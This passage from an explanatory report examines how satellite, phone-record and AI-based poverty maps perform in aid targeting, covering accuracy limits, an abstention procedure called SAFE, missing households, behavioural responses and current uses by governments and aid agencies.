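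Recall also depends on the size of the programme. The map's ρ with the census index was 0.85, yet the model found only 55% of the 100 poorest small divisions. It found 44% with satellite data alone and 34% with phone data alone. Algama and colleagues argue that R² can't measure who is left out at a given budget. They don't report an R² of their own, so their study doesn't directly show where R² and recall disagree, but it does show that a map can correlate highly with a census index and still miss many of the poorest divisions.

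Even a model that predicted the ground truth perfectly would have missed some of the poor, because the ground truth is an index of assets, not consumption. The index identified only 17 of the 25 larger divisions with the highest rates of consumption poverty. All the divisions it labelled as poor for training were rural, so the model had no examples of urban poverty to learn from.

### A high R² and a wrong decision

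Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues' satellite model of African neighbourhoods has an R² of 0.75, near the top of the range in recent papers. They set a poverty line at 20 on an index from 0 to 100 and classified each neighbourhood by the model's best estimate. The model still classified 20% of the neighbourhoods below the line as above it, and 13% of those above the line as below it.

This is because the individual estimates are imprecise. The range that should contain the true value 90% of the time was typically 29 points wide. A range that wide, centred on the average, runs from homes with basic floors and few durable goods to homes with televisions and refrigerators.

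One remedy is to let the model abstain when it can't place a neighbourhood clearly above or below the cutoff. This method measures the model's errors on a set of surveyed neighbourhoods, uses them to adjust the estimated range for each place, and classifies a place only if its whole range lies on one side of the cutoff. It kept errors in each direction at 5% while classifying 69% of cases.

A second procedure, SAFE, turns this into an aid programme:

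1. Exclude the places that are confidently above the line, with a cap on the share of poor places wrongly excluded.
2. Give aid directly to the places that are confidently below it.
3. Survey the rest, and give aid to those that turn out to be poor.

In simulations for 17 countries, each using a model trained only on other countries, SAFE delivered more aid per eligible neighbourhood than giving everyone the same amount or surveying everyone first. The second comparison favours SAFE because the researchers set the total budget equal to the cost of surveying every neighbourhood, so a full survey would leave no money for aid. How much SAFE saves in practice would depend on the real cost of surveys.

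The procedure works with any model that can produce a suitable range or score, so an agency could apply it to a vision-language model. But it needs a small, recent survey of the area where the programme will run, and its cap on wrongful exclusion holds only on average. If one region has a quarter of the poor neighbourhoods and all of the wrongly excluded ones, an overall exclusion rate of 5% means a rate of 20% in that region. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues suggest calibrating separately for each group that matters, but have not tried it.

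### Missing households and changed behaviour

Even accurate predictions don't guarantee fair targeting, partly because some households are missing from the data (Pritadrajati, 2026, *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?*).

After Togo chose its cantons, a second model used phone records to identify the poorest subscribers. In the rural programme, this approach identified 47% of the poor, compared with 33% for choosing by area alone. But 15% of people lived in households without a phone, whom a better model could not have reached. J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data* adds that traditional methods may do better when there is more time. In Bangladesh, phone data identified 32% of the poorest households, while a survey of housing, assets and similar characteristics identified 52% but cost more.

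The second reason is that people respond to eligibility rules. Pritadrajati studied cash transfers in Indonesia, where later rounds took employment status and occupation into account. In the first year after those rounds, formal employment fell by around 8%, mainly because fewer recipients moved into formal jobs. Recipients may have feared that a registered job would disqualify them from future help. The effect was short-lived, and it is unclear whether a rule that nobody can understand would make people more or less cautious.

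Any model that rates only districts will miss poor households in districts that look rich. People changing their behavior to qualify for aid is probably less of a problem with such models, because a family can turn down a formal job but can't do much about how its district looks from above.

### Uses in policy so far

Governments and aid agencies already use such maps. Besides Togo, Okamura and colleagues describe a programme in Kinshasa that chose 71 of 369 neighbourhoods by overcrowding, fragile housing, flood risk and access to jobs. At the time of their report, nobody knew how well that map predicted poverty. Their account of Nigeria is inconsistent. They write that the government never used its satellite-based poverty map for geographic targeting, but also that the map identified the poorest urban wards, where phone users then received text messages inviting them to register.

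The cash-aid charity GiveDirectly used flood data, wealth indicators and local advice to choose six wards in Nigeria's Kogi State in 2024. In Somalia, the World Food Programme's HungerMap Live helps staff decide which communities to help first, according to UN News (2026). DevelopmentAid's *In Somalia, AI is helping deliver food to hungry families* lists rainfall, floods, prices, conflict and nutrition among the data behind the agency's forecasts. Rediff's *How IIT-Kanpur's AI System Can Revolutionise Welfare Delivery* (2026) reports that the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh worked with IIT-Kanpur to demonstrate a "Family Score" that uses government records to find households in need.

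None of these accounts describes a language model estimating how poor or populous a place is. In the closest case, Google says a system built on its Gemini model helps GiveDirectly combine flood and population data to find out who needs aid most. Gemini connects the results of other models in that system, but a mistake in combining them could still misdirect aid.

No documented programme seems to have allocated money or supplies using a language model's own estimates of poverty, GDP, population or house prices, so harm from regional errors in these estimates is a risk rather than a documented outcome. Such errors can reach aid work through other AI tools. Humanitarian Practice Network's *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice* reports that models that detect damaged buildings in satellite images often learn from a narrow set of places and are less reliable elsewhere.

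Informal use of language models in aid targeting would be hard to detect. *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?*, a January 2026 survey by the Humanitarian Leadership Academy and Data Friendly Space, found that AI use in the humanitarian sector comes largely from individuals adopting commercial tools. If an aid worker asks a chatbot which districts are poorest and puts the answer in a plan, there may be no record of where the ranking came from.
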